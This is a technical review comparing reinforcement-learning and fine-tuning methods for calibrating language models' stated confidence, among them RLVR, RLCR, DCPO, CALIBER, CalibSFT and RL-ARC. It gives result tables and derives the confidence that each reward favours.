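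In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples each of common-sense questions or content moderation, and used the probability of the answer token as the confidence. The table gives the ECE of the 8B model. OpenBookQA and XSTest were not used in training.

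| Test | Before training | Supervised | RLVR | RLVR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 | 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 | 0.071 |
| XSTest | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.135 | 0.064 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all three model sizes on all four tests, but supervised tuning lowered it more every time. RLVR also raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the drop in ECE mostly to this gain in accuracy, because nearly all the probabilities stayed close to 1.

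They traced this to the reasoning. In 64 sampled outputs per question from the untrained models, 94.6% to 99.9% of answer tokens had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a reasoning trace with one from another question that had reached a different option, the answer switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability near 1. They conclude that RLVR cannot produce calibrated answer tokens because the model never generates any to reinforce. A right-or-wrong reward would not favour such tokens even if they existed.

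The supervised training in this study used only the correct option, not reasoning traces, so it was not distillation. The models also answered without a trace, which avoids the saturation that a written conclusion causes, and their training loss rewards accurate probabilities for the options. Either difference could explain the better calibration, so the study is not evidence that learning from traces calibrates a model better than reinforcement learning does. Testing the original models without a trace would help separate the two explanations.

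The last column of the table shows a correction that Yaldiz and colleagues propose. When the model answers correctly, they train the probability of the answer token towards 100%, and when it is wrong, they train it towards an even split over all $K$ options. This reduced ECE with little change in accuracy, but the target is biased upwards. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, this loss is lowest at a probability of $p + (1-p)/K$. For example, with two options, an answer with a 70% chance of being right is trained towards 85%.

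### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani and colleagues propose a simple change, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states a confidence $q$ after its answer. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A right answer earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. Guo and colleagues use the same reward, written in this second form. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

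$$E[R] = p(2q-q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model earns the most on average by stating the answer's true chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.40. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model still earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

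The correctness term is necessary because, with the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Not every penalty would work in its place. Calibration research often uses the logarithmic score, which also has its best value at $q = p$. With that penalty, the expected reward at the best confidence is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

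| Chance of being right | Squared penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is more than an answer would earn if its chance of being right were below about 65%. An answer with a 20% chance, for example, earns −0.30. A larger reward for correctness would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

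The proof for the squared penalty describes the best possible policy and does not guarantee that training will reach it. Under this reward, a right answer earns exactly $2q$ more than a wrong one given with the same confidence $q$. If a model states 10% on a hard problem, solving it earns 0.2 points more than failing, compared with 1 point under RLVR. Hard problems will therefore contribute less to the training unless the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. Damani and colleagues removed the usual rescaling, as did Finlay and colleagues.

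### What RLCR gains and costs

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for RLVR. Most of the benefit came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, its ECE rose only to 0.09. Adding a written analysis to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR was also slightly better calibrated on HotpotQA than a second 7B model trained only to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21 and the second model had 0.24.

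The other studies also trained models with RLCR, so its accuracy can be compared across settings. Each cell gives the RLVR result, then the RLCR result.

| Study and model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics | 72.9%, 72.7% | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.49, 0.25 |
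| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.2%, 65.3% | 43.9%, 44.0% | 0.52, 0.31 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 54.8% | 47.6%, 46.0% | 0.50, 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 66.0% | 47.2%, 51.0% | 0.48, 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.5%, 52.1% | 40.5%, 42.1% | 0.53, 0.28 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | 78.9%, 78.6% | 36.0%, 35.7% | 0.57, 0.29 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | 83.3%, 82.6% | 40.8%, 34.6% | 0.59, 0.24 |

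RLCR reduced ECE on unfamiliar questions by 40% to 60% in every row, but the resulting ECE of 0.20 to 0.31 is still poor. The loss of accuracy was usually small, with two exceptions. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 7 points in mathematics, and the 30B model's loss came almost entirely from GPQA, where its accuracy was 42.8% with RLCR and 59.9% with RLVR.

On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, RLCR's accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for an RLVR model that also stated its confidence. RLCR was more accurate than that model on three of the other four tests, and the difference over all five was 0.9 points. Ma and colleagues nevertheless present a loss of accuracy as a general weakness of RLCR.

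In mathematics, Damani and colleagues also tried a short phase of imitation before RLCR. They fine-tuned the base model on 500 of its own solutions, each followed by an analysis of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This gave the best calibration of any method they tried, with an ECE of 0.08 on familiar questions and 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. But it also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar questions to 43.8%, 7 points below RLCR alone.

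Damani and colleagues sampled several analyses of the same answer and found that the stated confidence usually varied little between them. Averaging the estimates improved the Brier score only modestly. But every analysis followed the same solution, so this test leaves out the trace noise that comes from reaching different solutions. When different solutions led to contradictory answers on unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in those answers often added up to more than 100%.

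### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR gives the whole output a single reward, so an error in the stated confidence also affects the training of the reasoning before it. DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, trains the reasoning tokens with a reward for correctness and the confidence tokens with a different reward. The target for the stated confidence is a mixture of the attempt's own result and the success rate of all attempts at the same problem.

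They justify the separation with a proof that, in an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy conflicts with the update that improves calibration. The proof treats the confidence of each trace as fixed, so the model can lower its average confidence only by writing its confident traces less often, and those are right more often than the others. But a model that states its confidence can avoid the conflict by writing the same trace with a lower number at the end.

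In their tests on mathematics, DCPO was 60.8% accurate on average with an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR was 56.5% accurate with an ECE of 0.139. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model with both methods, DCPO no longer had an accuracy advantage in mathematics, scoring 64.7% to RLCR's 65.3%. The ECEs on unfamiliar questions were also nearly the same, at 0.32 for DCPO and 0.31 for RLCR.

DCPO's confidence reward has its own flaw, which is that it penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target instead of the squared difference. If the model solves a problem 70% of the time and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 85% for a right attempt and 35% for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell right attempts from wrong ones should state 70%, but stating 85% gives it the smallest average penalty, because the median target, not the mean, minimises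 average absolute error.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains a model to state question confidence before its trace and answer confidence after it. The target for question confidence is the success rate over all attempts at the problem, as in the CaOPD method for self-distillation, and the target for answer confidence is whether the particular attempt was right. Training combines a reward for correctness with a squared penalty for the gap between each confidence and its target.

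The 7B model's ECE on familiar mathematics was 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR, and its accuracy was 0.9 points below that of RLVR. On the unfamiliar tests, ECE was 0.093 on GPQA, 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA. The 30B model did better on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.025 and an accuracy of 58.0%, so it avoided most of the loss that RLCR had caused there. But its ECE was 0.399 on SimpleQA, where it was right only 5% of the time. Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics questions to choose which version of each model to report and to measure its performance, so the results on familiar questions are probably somewhat optimistic.

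The researchers swapped the targets to check whether their pairing matters. CALIBER had a lower ECE than the swapped version on all three unfamiliar tests at both sizes. But the two versions also differed in their training schedule. The 7B CALIBER model trained for 400 steps on question confidence alone, then for at most 100 steps on all objectives, including correctness. The swapped model was rewarded for correctness from the start. Training for correctness tends to raise confidence on unfamiliar questions, so some of CALIBER's advantage may come from having had less of that training.

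The comparison also included a method in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning. With this method, the 30B model learned its average success rate but almost nothing about which answers were wrong. Its ECE was an excellent 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, and its Brier score of 0.143 was almost exactly the 0.142 that a constant forecast equal to its accuracy would score.

### A wider range of confidence before training

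Wang and colleagues found a practical obstacle to all of these rewards. Before reinforcement learning, three different models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so it rarely gets to reward low confidence. If the model states the value $q_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the update to that value's score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

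where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $q_i$ and $\bar u$ is the average reward over all the values. A value that the model states once in a thousand answers therefore gets a tiny update, even if it would be the right one. During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Afterwards it was 39 points less accurate on one mathematics test than on another, yet its average confidence differed by only about 10 points.

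The proposed solution, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question from the model itself and replaces the confidence in each with the average of the question's success rate and that answer's score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the success rate is 60%, right answers get 80% confidence and wrong ones get 30%. It then selects equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. The model learns reasoning only from the correct answers but learns confidence from all of them. This keeps low-confidence examples, most of which a filter for correct answers would discard.

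| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.173 |

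CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five methods tested, on both kinds of question, without reducing average accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, CalibSFT alone was better calibrated than RLCR, but its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for RLCR and 0.71 for the two combined. Imitation set the general level of confidence well, and reinforcement learning helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

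### Confidence in the reasoning itself

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, trains the model to write its confidence that its reasoning is sound, $q_r$, as well as its confidence in the answer, $q$. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty of $\lambda_1(q-q_r)^2$ if the answer is right or $\lambda_2 q_r^2$ if it is wrong, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights.

All three models were better calibrated with RL-ARC than with RLCR. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.28 to 0.19, and accuracy in mathematics recovered from 52.1% to 56.7%, still below the 59.5% reached with RLVR. However, every kind of reinforcement learning lowered the distilled model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions. With RL-ARC, that accuracy fell from 46.0% to 43.3%.

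The penalty also changes which confidence earns the most. With equal weights $\lambda$, the best stated confidence for an answer with a chance $p$ of being right is

$$q = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this is about 63% instead of 70%. RL-ARC therefore rewards some underconfidence, which could help on unfamiliar questions simply by offsetting the usual overconfidence. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation, because its ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.20 to 0.16 while its AUROC stayed at 0.54.

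But the bias cannot be the whole explanation. In a test with only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE was 0.15, the lowest of all. That penalty does not contain $q$, so the optimal confidence in the answer is still $p$. The model may have stated lower confidence in its answers because it had learned to state low confidence in its reasoning.

### Marking doubt during the trace

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a special marker, `<uncertain>`, while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 points with the marker and −2 without it. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the marker increases the expected reward when

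$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p)$$

that is, when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. The reward therefore teaches the model to report whether its chance of success is above or below one threshold, which contains less information than a probability.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this gain came from better formatting, because the untrained model gave a final answer in the required form only 58.9% of the time. The markers appeared throughout the traces, so software could use them to look up a missing fact before the model reached its answer.
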